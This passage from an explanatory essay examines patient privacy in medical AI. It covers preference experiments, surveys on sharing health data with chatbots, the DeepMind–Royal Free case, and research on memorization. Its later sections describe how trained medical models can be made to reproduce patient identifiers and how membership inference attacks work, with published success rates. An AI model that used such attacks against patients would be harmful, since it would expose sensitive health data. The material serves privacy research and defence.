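Most choice experiments on medical AI leave out privacy. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of patients, clinicians and the general public. Going by the review's breakdown of features, only 11 of the studies included privacy. It was never the most important feature, and in 5 of the 11 it was the least important. The AI's effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 situations that the 27 studies covered, such as diagnosing depression or screening for breast cancer.

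Privacy ranked first in none of the eleven studies, which is stronger evidence than a single study and makes it unlikely that patients usually put privacy ahead of accuracy when both are on offer. The review's figures on what people would pay support this. In an Australian study of radiotherapy, participants would pay the equivalent of US $79 for AI that assists staff rather than working alone, but only $2 for a change in the rules on consent to the use of their data. In a Chinese study of health chatbots, participants would pay $1.62 for very practical information and $0.12 to stop the chatbot from collecting background information. These examples exaggerate the contrast because the review lists only the highest and lowest values from each study, which leaves out studies where privacy came somewhere in the middle.

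*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes another Australian experiment, in which women chose between screening programmes that differed in privacy, accuracy, waiting time and three other features. According to the review, the women wouldn't accept a longer wait for their results in exchange for a change in how the programme used their data. But the comparison was between using data only for a woman's own care and also using them to improve screening or for research, and many women may welcome those extra uses. An average near zero can mean that nobody cares, or that supporters and opponents cancel each other out.

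Zhang and colleagues also warn that a feature looks less important when its options are close together. This is because researchers usually calculate a feature's importance by taking the difference in value between its best and worst options and dividing it by the sum of those differences for all features. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an AI's accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while the wait for a diagnosis was never more than 30 minutes.

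For an imaginary patient, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to a system's value. The patient's preferences stay the same in every row below, and only the options on offer change.

| Options in the experiment | Range for accuracy | Range for data handling | Range for waiting time | Importance of data handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 60% to 100%; opt-out or opt-in | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 13% |
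| Accuracy of 90% to 100%; opt-out or opt-in | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Accuracy of 90% to 100%; sale of named records or opt-in | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 58% |

Privacy ranks last in the first experiment and first in the third. Any summary of how much privacy matters to this patient therefore has to state which data practices and levels of accuracy the patient was choosing between. Experiments are most useful when they offer options that patients might really face. If every approved heart monitor is about equally accurate, the second row is a better guide than the first.

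The choices in all 27 studies were also hypothetical. The review cites an estimate that experiments of this kind correctly predict more than 93% of real choices, but none of the 27 checked its predictions against what people did. This doubt applies to accuracy and oversight as well as privacy, but it may be greater for privacy because many real patients will skip the consent screen.

### When perceived privacy changes and data handling doesn't

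Other studies measure how private people feel a system is. In early 2024, Wang, Legg and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in healthcare*, showed 12 imaginary exchanges with ChatGPT to 98 people in the UK. In half of them, ChatGPT diagnosed a patient from their symptoms. In the other half, it acted as an assistant and answered questions about a doctor's diagnosis. The answers came with reasons, a stated confidence of 81%, or no explanation. The researchers had written all the answers in advance.

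Participants rated trust on a five-point scale and perceived privacy on a seven-point scale. The privacy questions covered how much control people felt they had over their information and how risky providing it seemed.

| ChatGPT's role and explanation | Trust (1 to 5) | Perceived privacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, no explanation | 2.85 | 4.02 |
| Diagnosis, 81% sure | 2.85 | 3.97 |
| Diagnosis, with reasons | 2.66 | 3.79 |
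| Assistant, no explanation | 2.75 | 3.83 |
| Assistant, 81% sure | 2.89 | 4.01 |
| Assistant, with reasons | 3.14 | 4.05 |

On average, people trusted ChatGPT slightly more as an assistant than as a diagnostician (2.93 versus 2.79), but its role did not significantly affect how private they perceived it to be. Trust can therefore change without a matching change in perceived privacy.

In the individual rows, however, the assistant that gave reasons scored highest on both trust and privacy, and the two lowest scores for trust went with the two lowest scores for privacy. Giving reasons didn't change what data ChatGPT stored or who it shared that data with. People's sense of privacy seems to depend partly on their impression of the whole exchange, so a survey that finds low perceived privacy hasn't necessarily found a problem with how data is handled.

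Wang, Legg and colleagues suggest that detailed reasons from a diagnostician can feel intrusive. But each type of answer always went with the same medical conditions, which could be a simpler explanation for the result. The diagnostician gave reasons for diabetes and pregnancy but not for chickenpox and eczema. A 19-year-old's pregnancy is more sensitive than a rash, and that alone could have lowered perceived privacy. The assistant's unexplained answers confirmed multiple sclerosis and a stroke, for which a one-line reply may seem careless. The researchers put the exchanges in random order, but this doesn't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of the medical condition.

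The differences are also small, at most about half a point for trust and a quarter of a point for privacy. Participants were 25 years old on average, 80 of the 98 were women, and none were asking about an illness of their own.

### Visible AI in health insurance

One study suggests that AI can lower trust without clearly raising concern about privacy. Zarifis, Kawalek and Azadegan (2020), in *Evaluating If Trust and Personal Information Privacy Concerns Are Barriers to Using...*, showed UK residents one of two ways to buy health insurance online. In the first, shown to 221 people, employees took part and any AI was hidden. In the second, shown to 217 others, AI handled every step and people were told so. Average trust was lower with visible AI (3.70 against 4.02 on a seven-point scale). Average privacy concern was higher (4.16 against 3.88), but that difference was not statistically significant.

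The researchers conclude that the fall in trust was significant and the rise in privacy concern was not. But the test they report compared how strongly each was linked to willingness to use the insurance when the AI was visible and when it wasn't, not these averages. The link with trust was weaker when the AI was visible (0.41 against 0.54), a difference that just reached significance. The link with privacy concern hardly changed (−0.21 against −0.22).

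The significant result is that trust was less closely tied to the decision to buy when people could see the AI, not that they trusted it less. Average trust fell by 0.31 and average privacy concern rose by a similar amount, 0.28, so the study gives no good reason to think that visible AI affects one and not the other.

The study also can't separate the effect of visible AI from the effect of losing human staff, because the two changed together. Zarifis and colleagues nevertheless suggest that insurers with no legal duty to disclose their use of AI may decide not to be explicit about it. This might preserve customers' trust, but only by hiding information many of them would want to consider.

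### Why correlations don't settle which causes which

In surveys, people who worry about their data often trust AI less. Worry may reduce trust, but distrust could also cause worry. A patient who thinks a company is incompetent has reason to doubt both its diagnoses and its security. Some other factor could also cause both the worry and the distrust.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have had a bad experience with a company and 100 haven't. In the first group, 80 patients worry about their data, and 20% trust the company's AI, whether they worry or not. In the second group, 20 worry, and 80% trust the AI, again whether they worry or not. Across all 200 patients, 32 of the 100 who worry trust the AI, compared with 68 of the 100 who don't. A survey would show a strong link between worry and distrust, even though relieving the worry wouldn't change anyone's trust.

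Many researchers analyse such surveys with structural equation models, which estimate several links at once and usually appear as a diagram of boxes and arrows. The researchers choose the direction of each arrow beforehand, so the arrows are assumptions about cause, not findings. They then use the survey answers to estimate how strong each link is if the diagram is right. A model with an arrow reversed may fit the same answers equally well.

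*The Impact of AI Perceived Transparency on Trust in AI Recommendations* (2025) reports a survey of 406 users of AI health apps in two Iranian provinces. The researchers expected privacy concern to weaken the links between trust and perceived transparency, fairness and user control. Instead, the link between perceived fairness and trust was stronger among users who worried more about privacy. This result is hard to interpret. Perhaps worried people look harder for signs of fair treatment, but this was the only significant result of the three tests (p = 0.04). If privacy concern affected none of the links, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong roughly 11% of the time.

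The choice of participants could also distort the link between worry and trust. Everyone in the Iranian survey already used an AI health app. People who lost trust because of their worries may have deleted their apps or never installed one, so the worried users who remained may have been unusually trusting. The survey could therefore underestimate how much worry reduces trust.

Randomly assigning people to different data rules avoids most of these problems. But if more people believed the same diagnosis under stricter rules, the reason could be either that they worried less about privacy or that the rules made the company look competent. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how much people worry without changing their opinion of the company, for example by telling some of them about a data breach at an unrelated hospital.

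## Why people worry about privacy and give AI their health data anyway

Many people who worry about privacy share their health data with AI anyway. In a poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 77% were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. The poll also found that 32% had used AI for health advice in the past year, and 41% of those users had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. Of those who had uploaded it, 65% were concerned about its privacy.

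### How wide the gap is

Researchers call a mismatch of this kind the privacy paradox. But KFF's figures also suggest that concerned people were less likely to upload. Uploaders made up 13% of all adults, so concerned uploaders made up about 8.5% (65% of 13%) and the other uploaders about 4.5%. Dividing by the 77% of adults who were concerned and the 23% who weren't gives the share of each group that uploaded:

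8.5 / 77 ≈ 11% and 4.5 / 23 ≈ 20%.

By this rough estimate, concerned adults uploaded about half as often as other adults. The estimate is based on only about 190 uploaders, and some of them may have stopped worrying after they uploaded something and nothing bad happened. Many uploaders were also only mildly concerned, since just a quarter were "very concerned".

In the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Of these users, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. Most users could be described as either relaxed or uneasy, depending on how the "somewhat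 comfortable" group is counted.

Older people seem more willing to ask AI health questions than to give it their records. AARP, an organization for older Americans, surveyed 1,031 adults aged 50 and over in February 2026. Among those who used AI, 41% had asked it a health question, but only 11% had shared a document such as a test result, and 4% had connected their medical records or a wellness app. AARP's 11% is not directly comparable with KFF's 41%, because AARP's figure includes people who used AI for anything. If everyone who shared a document had also asked a health question, about 27% of those who asked one shared a document.

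Privacy was only one reason for this restraint. In the AARP survey, 69% of older adults, including those who didn't use AI, were not comfortable sharing health information with a health-specific AI tool. When asked why they weren't fully comfortable, 63% said they preferred a doctor to explain their health, and 61% feared that someone would share or sell their information without consent.

### Five explanations and how to test them

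There are at least five explanations for why a worried person might still upload a test result.

| Explanation | The person's reasoning | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | The answer is worth the risk | Uploads fall if the answer becomes less useful or the risk grows |
| No alternative | A doctor costs too much or has no appointments | Uploads fall if the person can see a doctor soon and for free |
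| Resignation | Companies will get the data whatever I do | People start protecting their data once they believe that a privacy control works |
| Mistaken belief | The law or the company keeps the data confidential | Uploads fall once people learn the facts |
| Cheap concern | I said I was worried because someone asked | Few people give up anything for privacy, even when it costs little |

The surveys included none of these tests. Respondents gave their own reasons, which are weaker evidence because people may not know why they did something or may prefer a reason that sounds sensible. The idea that people weigh benefit against risk is also hard to disprove, because we can describe almost any upload as worth the risk to the person who made it. It therefore explains little unless we can measure the benefit and the risk separately from the decision.

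### Cost and convenience

In KFF's poll, the most common reason people gave for using AI for health was wanting quick information or support, which 65% of users called a major reason. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19%, and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was one for 18%. Lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000, compared with 19% of all users.

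Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. We would expect the opposite if a lack of affordable care were the main reason people do so. But richer people also use chatbots more in general, so cost may still drive many of the poorer users. KFF's figures on insurance suggest that cost matters most for mental health. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI for mental health advice (30% compared with 14%), but the two groups were about equally likely to have asked about physical health.

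For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month. Ten of them said professional help was too expensive or otherwise inaccessible. One, a student with a part-time job, wanted to see a counsellor but "just didn't have the money for it".

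People who confide in a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist don't need to tell it their name. Ten of the 21 users tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out or disguising details. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. These users seem to have weighed benefit against risk in a fairly strict sense, because they tried to keep the benefit while reducing the risk.

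The other 11 took no precautions, some for more than one reason. Seven recognized that they might be harmed but cared more about immediate relief, five thought protection was pointless, and five hoped their data would help other people. The wish to help others, which isn't among the five explanations above, also motivated many of the people willing to donate their medical records.

### Mistaken beliefs about protection

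Seven of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed believed that health privacy laws such as HIPAA protected their conversations, although these laws generally don't cover consumer chatbots. In AARP's survey, 34% of older adults believed that if an AI tool called itself "HIPAA compliant", regulations would keep anything they entered confidential. More (57%) didn't know who would have access to their information, so uncertainty about privacy may be more common than mistaken confidence in it.

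A Chinese study shows how someone can worry about privacy in general and still feel safe in a particular conversation. For *Prevalence Overshadows Concerns?*, Liu, Hu and colleagues built a health chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and, in March 2024, had 846 people consult it and then answer a questionnaire. Although 88.4% of participants said they were concerned about health privacy, 67% thought the consultation was unlikely to breach theirs. 73.2% gave the chatbot personal information such as their age. Of the 619 who did, 244 said it was because they trusted the model to keep the information confidential.

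Participants had agreed to OpenAI's terms, and the researchers had linked to its privacy policy. The researchers deliberately didn't spell out that OpenAI could review what people typed and use it for training, because real users would also have to find this out for themselves. The study had no comparison group that was told this plainly, so we don't know how many people would have shared less if told. The 73.2% is also weak evidence of carelessness, because telling a chatbot your age is a small disclosure. Participants were mostly under 35, and some may have felt safe because they were taking part in a university study.

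Mistaken beliefs explain less about the uploaders in KFF's poll, because most of them were concerned about the privacy of what they had uploaded. Someone who is sure that the law protects a test result has little reason to worry about its privacy. Someone with a vaguer belief, such as that the company is probably careful, could still worry somewhat.

### When concern costs nothing

The Next Web (2026) reports that 71% of Americans in Pew's surveys agreed that AI will make personal data less secure. Answering a survey question doesn't commit anyone to acting on the answer, so a person can agree with that statement and upload a blood test to an AI the same afternoon.

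Liu and colleagues also asked participants how acceptable it would be for various recipients, such as relatives or the company running the model, to receive information from a health consultation. On a scale from −2 to 2, people who said they cared about health privacy gave an average rating of 0.48, and the others gave 0.12. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but we would expect the opposite pattern if concern made people more restrictive. Some participants may tend to agree with any questionnaire item, which would raise both their stated concern and their acceptance.

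General privacy attitudes predicted people's answers poorly in other studies too. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well AI models could predict the answers that 1,000 people, including 200 from Liu and colleagues' study, had given to questions about sharing data. The models often did worse when given only a person's privacy attitudes than when given only the person's experience with AI. Answers about health consultations were the hardest to predict. Even the best model matched only 40.4% of the answers across the five studies, so the poor predictions may be partly due to the models' limitations. The models were also mostly predicting survey answers rather than observed behavior.

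Privacy concerns may still affect what people do. In KFF's data, concerned adults seem to have uploaded less than others. Kikuchi and colleagues found a bigger difference for attitudes to AI in general. Of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI, 21% used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. Asking people about a specific risk will probably predict their behavior better than asking whether privacy matters.

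### Two kinds of resignation

The clearest examples of resignation come from 2023 interviews with 22 UK adults, eight of whom had experience of a mental health condition. According to the University of Southampton's *Users engage with online health platforms despite privacy concerns* (2026), 12 of the 22 said they didn't trust the internet in general, but they kept using it and accepting cookie settings that made them uncomfortable. Distrust was about as common among people with a mental health condition as among the others.

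The participants' remarks describe two different problems with refusing. One person said that "if you don't accept, you can't use the majority of online services". *I don't trust it, but I have to trust it* (Gentry, Nichele and colleagues, 2024) quotes another person from the same interviews, who thinks refusing achieves nothing: companies look good by asking about cookies, "but your answer doesn't really matter". A service that works just as well without the data would help the first person, but the second would also need some reason to believe that the company respects a refusal.

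Although the interviews also covered online health apps, both of these remarks were about cookies. Participants had done a 20-minute mental training exercise beforehand, but they hadn't given an AI their medical records. The study therefore shows that people use services they distrust, but not how many users of health chatbots feel resigned. In Kwesi and colleagues' study, five of the 21 chatbot users felt resigned. Resignation also fits poorly with AARP's finding that most older AI users hadn't shared any documents, since people who thought their data were already lost would have little reason to withhold them.

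### Whether a machine is an easier listener

Some people use chatbots to protect their privacy. In KFF's poll, 36% of those who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of all adults, or just over half of those who used chatbots for health, did so to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. In China, 258 participants said they would use such a service because it protected their privacy, since they "don't have to tell anyone". These people want to keep something from people they know, while KFF's question about the privacy of data in AI tools concerns a different audience.

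*Advice from a Doctor or AI?* (2024) reports three studies of remote monitoring, in which a device at home sends readings such as blood pressure to a care provider. Participants trusted doctors more than AI and were more willing to disclose readings to an adviser they trusted more. But among participants with the same level of trust, those dealing with AI disclosed more readily.

An invented formula shows how these results fit together. Suppose that willingness to disclose is

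W = 0.6T + 0.3A,

where T is trust in the adviser, from 1 to 7, and A is 1 for an AI and 0 for a doctor. If patients rate their trust in a doctor at 6 and in an AI at 5, W is 3.6 for the doctor and 3.3 for the AI, so the doctor learns more. If they rate both at 5, W is 3.0 for the doctor and 3.3 for the AI. The machine has an advantage as a listener, but in this example its disadvantage in trust is larger.

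The comparison at equal trust is less reliable than it looks, because researchers can decide who gets advice from an AI but not how much each person trusts it. People who trust an AI as much as others trust a doctor may be unusually keen on technology and disclose more for that reason. Fear of leaks doesn't seem to explain the result, since the source of the advice made no difference to how risky people thought disclosure was for their security and privacy. Fear of judgment might explain it. A blood pressure reading is hardly embarrassing in itself, but a patient who has stopped taking their tablets may not want a doctor to see it.

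A series of marketing experiments seems to show the opposite. *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust* (Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli, 2024) reports two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 participants. In one, 188 people imagined telling either an AI or an employee at their bank about their savings. Their trust in the bank averaged 5.07 with the AI and 5.60 with the employee. In a pilot study, people who imagined giving their contact details to an internet provider expected an AI to share the conversation with a larger audience than an employee would (3.68 against 2.89 on a seven-point scale). Lefkeli and colleagues argue that this larger imagined audience makes people feel exploited, which lowers their trust in the company. The effect was stronger among people who worried more about privacy, and a promise of confidentiality weakened it.

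But disclosure may not be the whole cause. The same pilot study included people who gave no details, and they also expected a somewhat larger audience with the AI (3.87 against 3.58). That gap wasn't significant, but it also didn't differ significantly from the gap among people who gave details. People may therefore think less of a company for using AI, whether or not they tell it anything. The scenarios were also about customer service, where an employee is a stranger, so the results may not carry over to a choice between a chatbot and a family doctor.

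Both sets of results can be true because they measure different things. The blood pressure studies measured whether people would disclose something to an adviser. The marketing experiments measured what people thought of the company after imagining that they had already disclosed it. Someone might tell a chatbot how much they drink because it won't disapprove, and afterwards wonder how many of the company's employees can read the conversation. A machine can make people less afraid of being judged but more afraid of being overheard, so a company that replaces staff with AI could learn more about its customers and lose some of their trust.

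### Whether use counts as trust

There are good reasons to treat people's use of AI as trust. A person who uploads a psychiatric history chooses to depend on the company and has a lot to lose if it mishandles the data. Uploading it also takes more commitment than answering a survey question. In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had used AI for advice on physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who hadn't.

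The same figures also show that people can use AI without trusting it much. Nearly a third of those users didn't trust AI even a fair amount, and only 18% of all health users said a major reason for using AI was that they found it as reliable as a health care provider. More than half (58%) of those who asked about physical health later followed up with a doctor, and some of them may have been checking the answer. Not using AI doesn't show distrust either. Non-users made up nearly two in five of the adults who trusted AI on physical health, because they far outnumber users. People might also come to trust AI by using it, if they start out of curiosity and like the answers.

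The case against inferring trust from use is stronger for individuals, because people can rely on things they doubt. Across a population, use is reasonable evidence that people trust AI's answers. It is much weaker evidence that they trust the company with their data, since most uploaders in KFF's poll were worried about privacy. Use would be better evidence of trust in the company if people had an affordable alternative, knew where their data would go and could get equally good help without sharing it. The student who couldn't pay for a counsellor had no affordable alternative, and she assumed that ChatGPT's terms bound it to the same confidentiality as a therapist. Her conversations with it are much better evidence that she needed help than that she trusted OpenAI with what she said.

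## Data risks in building medical AI

The risk of training a model on people's health data depends on what developers collect, what they remove before training and how much of the rest the model retains. Researchers can measure some of this, and most of the good measurements date from 2025 and 2026.

### Collecting too much, and using it for something else

Developers often can't tell in advance which parts of a record will help a model. Storage is cheap and a second request to a hospital can take months, so they have a reason to ask for everything at once. Every extra field adds to what a thief could steal or an employee could misuse, even if it doesn't improve the model. A note about an abortion adds little to software that predicts kidney failure from blood tests, but a breach would expose the note along with the test results.

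Secondary use is a separate problem that can arise even when developers take only the data they need. Most jurisdictions treat model training as a secondary use of health data, according to *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026). Training usually goes ahead under broad consent or a waiver, so patients rarely learn that a particular model used their records. This practice has some justification, because asking a million former patients for consent is expensive, and those who reply may differ medically from those who don't. But a waiver leaves only the hospital and its review committee to ask whether the developer needs all the data.

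### 1.6 million records for a kidney app

Both problems came up in Britain's best-known dispute over health data and an AI company. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share records with DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app to alert doctors when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The trust handed over identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, with some records dating from the previous five years. New Scientist revealed the agreement in April 2016 and reported that the data would include details of HIV status, overdoses and abortions.

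Streams applied a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula, and DeepMind said it had not used AI on the records, although people often describe the case as one about training AI. The trust argued that it had shared the data for patients' direct care, for which doctors can normally rely on implied consent. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken data protection law. The trust had used the records to test the app before doctors relied on it, and had not told patients enough for them to expect this. The regulator was also not persuaded that the tests needed 1.6 million records.

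The regulator required the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an outside audit, but didn't fine it or stop it from using Streams. The audit, published in 2018, found the trust's current use of the app lawful. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and it had already replaced the original agreement with a more detailed one. Its Streams team moved to Google in 2019, which critics saw as a breach of earlier assurances that patient data would stay separate from Google. A former patient sued on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, but in December 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to let the claim proceed. The claim relied only on what all the patients had in common, which was too little to show that each of them had a case.

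There is little direct evidence that the DeepMind affair changed public trust. No published survey seems to have measured trust among the hospitals' patients before and after the news. The lawsuit shows that some people objected, but not how many. *Artificial intelligence for good health* (Murphy, Di Ruggiero and colleagues, 2021) found privacy and trust among the common concerns in 103 publications, most of them from 2014 to 2018, but these were the concerns of scholars and institutions and may not match those of patients. More than a million people in England opted out of the secondary use of their NHS records in June 2021, alarmed by a new plan to collect records from family doctors. It is not known how many of them also had DeepMind in mind.

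### What removing names leaves behind

The Royal Free sent records with names, but most developers receive records without them. Even then, as the UK Biobank volunteer's case showed, a few dates and an operation can be enough to identify someone. With scans, the image itself can also identify the patient. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* lists the shape of the face in a brain scan and an unusual skeletal feature in an X-ray as possible routes to re-identification. A developer can blur the face in a brain scan, but can't blur an unusual bone in an X-ray if the model is meant to analyse the bones.

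### Text that a model can repeat

A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text. No general rule predicts that a patient's name is Smith, so a model can get better at predicting that word only by storing it. If someone later types the opening of that patient's record, the model may produce the rest.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested whether a model memorizes the patient records it is trained on. They took a version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, and trained it further on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to suggest diagnoses. Its first suggestion was then correct for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6% before the training. But when the researchers gave it the beginnings of the training records, its 10,000 continuations included 3,192 identifying details from those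 records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

The figure of 3,192 isn't a count of exposed patients, because one record can supply several dates and a name may belong to the doctor who signed a report. The researchers had deliberately left the identifiers in to see what the model would retain. Removing them first would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. A manual check of 200 continuations that clearly overlapped with their sources found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed. It also found 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of drug use or a death in the family, that standard lists of identifiers don't cover.

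How much the model leaks also depends on how much of the record someone already has. Given the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), 2.3% of the continuations reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row, compared with 28.2% given 500 tokens. Even before the model was trained on Yale's records, the rate with 500 tokens was 7.2%, probably because hospital notes are full of stock phrases.

Stopping training early does not fully prevent memorization. In a related model, memorization had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Deleting duplicate records also has limits. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that a slightly altered copy of a passage can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and that standard methods of removing duplicates miss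 these altered copies. Doctors often copy yesterday's note and change a line, so hospital records probably contain many such copies.

### Telling memory from medical knowledge

Many medical models learn from coded lists of diagnoses, tests and drugs instead of prose. Memorization is harder to recognize in these models, because a good model should be able to infer conditions that are missing from a patient's record. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied a model that predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain type of immune cell. HIV often affects that count, so a competent doctor might have suspected the same thing. In another case, the model was given little except a 48-year-old's history of falls and a short emergency visit, and it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations.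 The researchers flagged this as possible memorization, but the model may have inferred it from the falls, which drinking can cause.

They test such cases by changing a personal detail, such as age, and asking again. A prediction that barely changes probably rests on a general pattern, but if it changes sharply when the age shifts by a year or two, the model may have memorized one person's data. When given only a patient's age, the model revealed nothing sensitive.

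In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) found a cleaner way to separate memorization from medical knowledge. Before training, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge can't predict a random label, so a model that gets it right more often than chance must have memorized something about the patient. They measured success by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

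A model trained on 228,508 patients scored 0.549 for those patients and 0.500 for others. That is real memorization, but too weak to be much use against any one person. The researchers also gave a model trained on the same patients the start of a record to see whether it would reveal a diagnosis of depression. It produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for depressed patients in the training set and 16.8% for depressed patients outside it, so training on a patient's record made no visible difference. A better attack might still succeed, and in many records the diagnosis came too late for this test to reach.

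When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered their labels almost perfectly. The reassuring result for the large hospital dataset therefore can't be carried over to a model that a specialist clinic trains on a few hundred patients.

### Membership inference at an HIV clinic

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. Models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on records they were trained on, so the attacker can look for signs of that extra confidence, even if the model never repeats its training data. The attacker learns only about membership in the training set, but that can be enough to compromise the person's privacy.

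Take a model trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, and an attack that flags 5% of the people in the training set and 1% of the people outside it. An attacker tries it on 10,000 people. If half of them are in the training set, the attack flags 250 of the 5,000 members and 50 of the 5,000 non-members. A flagged person is then a member with probability 250/300, or 83%. If only one in a hundred is in the training set, the attack flags 5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, and the probability is 5/104, or about 5%. In general, if π is the share of candidates who are members, the probability is

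0.05π / (0.05π + 0.01(1 − π)).

The attack is the same in both cases, but the attacker's prior knowledge differs. For instance, the attacker may know that the candidates were all patients of one hospital, or only that they live in a city. The attacker learns almost nothing when someone isn't flagged, because the attack misses 95% of members.

Membership in this training set would reveal that someone had been a patient of the clinic and very probably had HIV, though some patients may have come only for a test or preventive drugs. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) makes the same point about models trained only on cancer patients. Membership in a general hospital's training set reveals much less, perhaps only where a person received care.

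The table applies the arithmetic to published attacks. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a language model that answers questions about health records, using 10,000 questions and answers from its training data and 10,000 that it hadn't seen. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) attacked models that look for 14 findings in chest X-rays from Stanford. Each model had a large ready-made network, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small "head" trained to read diagnoses from that list.

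| Model | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member, if half are | The same, if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV clinic (invented) | 5% | 1% | 83% | 5% |
| Llemr | 1.6% | 1% | 61% | 1.6% |
| X-rays, general biomedical network, simple head | 0.5% | 0.1% | 82% | 5% |
| X-rays, radiology network, simple head | 2.9% | 0.1% | 97% | 23% |
| X-rays, radiology network, complex head | 12.4% | 0.1% | 99% | 56% |

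The attack on Llemr is barely better than guessing. In the last row, a flagged person is more likely than not to be a member, even when members are rare. Askari and Golnari call their results for the radiology network an upper bound because the network's makers had already used the same X-ray collection to build it.

The last two rows also show that some leakage brings no gain in accuracy. The complex head scored 0.766 for diagnosis and the simple one 0.772, so a developer could have avoided most of the risk without losing accuracy. Few developers would notice the leakage, since the usual tests of diagnostic performance don't measure it.

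### When the average hides the exposed

A privacy attack that is weak on average may still work very well against particular people. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of each of seven medical datasets, so that for every patient they could compare models that had used that patient's records with models that had not. Across all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but for a small number of patients it succeeded almost every time.

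That number grew with the size of the model. On a set of skin images, no patients were almost perfectly identifiable from the smallest model. In larger models, the share rose to one in 10,000, then one in 1,000, then one in 10. The largest was also much better at diagnosis, so unlike with the X-ray heads, developers would have to give up accuracy to reduce the risk. This trade-off arises partly because a model can do well on rare conditions only by learning a lot from the few examples it has, which makes those examples easier to detect.

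Such audits give the simulated attacker more help than a real attacker would have. Knolle and colleagues therefore also attacked two public chest X-ray models as an outsider might, with only one other public model for comparison. The attacks had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attacks may have partly picked up differences between the hospitals' images.

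An attacker doesn't always need a patient's full record. For some patients in an emergency department dataset, age, sex, main complaint and vital signs were enough for the attack. For some heart patients, one of the 12 signals in a standard ECG was enough, the same one a smartwatch records. An employer or a relative could plausibly have information like this without knowing which clinic the person attends, so they could still learn something new from the attack.

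### A model that remembers a returning patient

Memorization can also harm patients without an attacker. In work on memorization bias, Knolle and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose three normal ECGs were used to train a model. Years later she has a heart attack, and the same model is used to interpret her new ECG. Because her ECGs resemble one another, the new one partly matches what the model memorized, which biases the model towards classifying it as normal.

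The researchers tested this by training models with and without each patient's older records and comparing the models' predictions on the newer ones. Most changes were small, but a few predicted probabilities moved by more than 70 percentage points. Some effects remained more than 25 years after the patient's last record in the training data. When patients came back with a new condition, models trained on their older records missed it more often. Those models did better when patients' health hadn't changed, so a test on returning patients could make a model look more accurate than it is.

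The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, even though the researchers had deliberately included many patients with new conditions and the readings did not get the usual check by a doctor. The finding matters mostly because it is hard to act on. A hospital could protect Alice by not using the model on her, but because the training records were de-identified, nobody can easily tell that hers were among them.

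### Patients missing from the data

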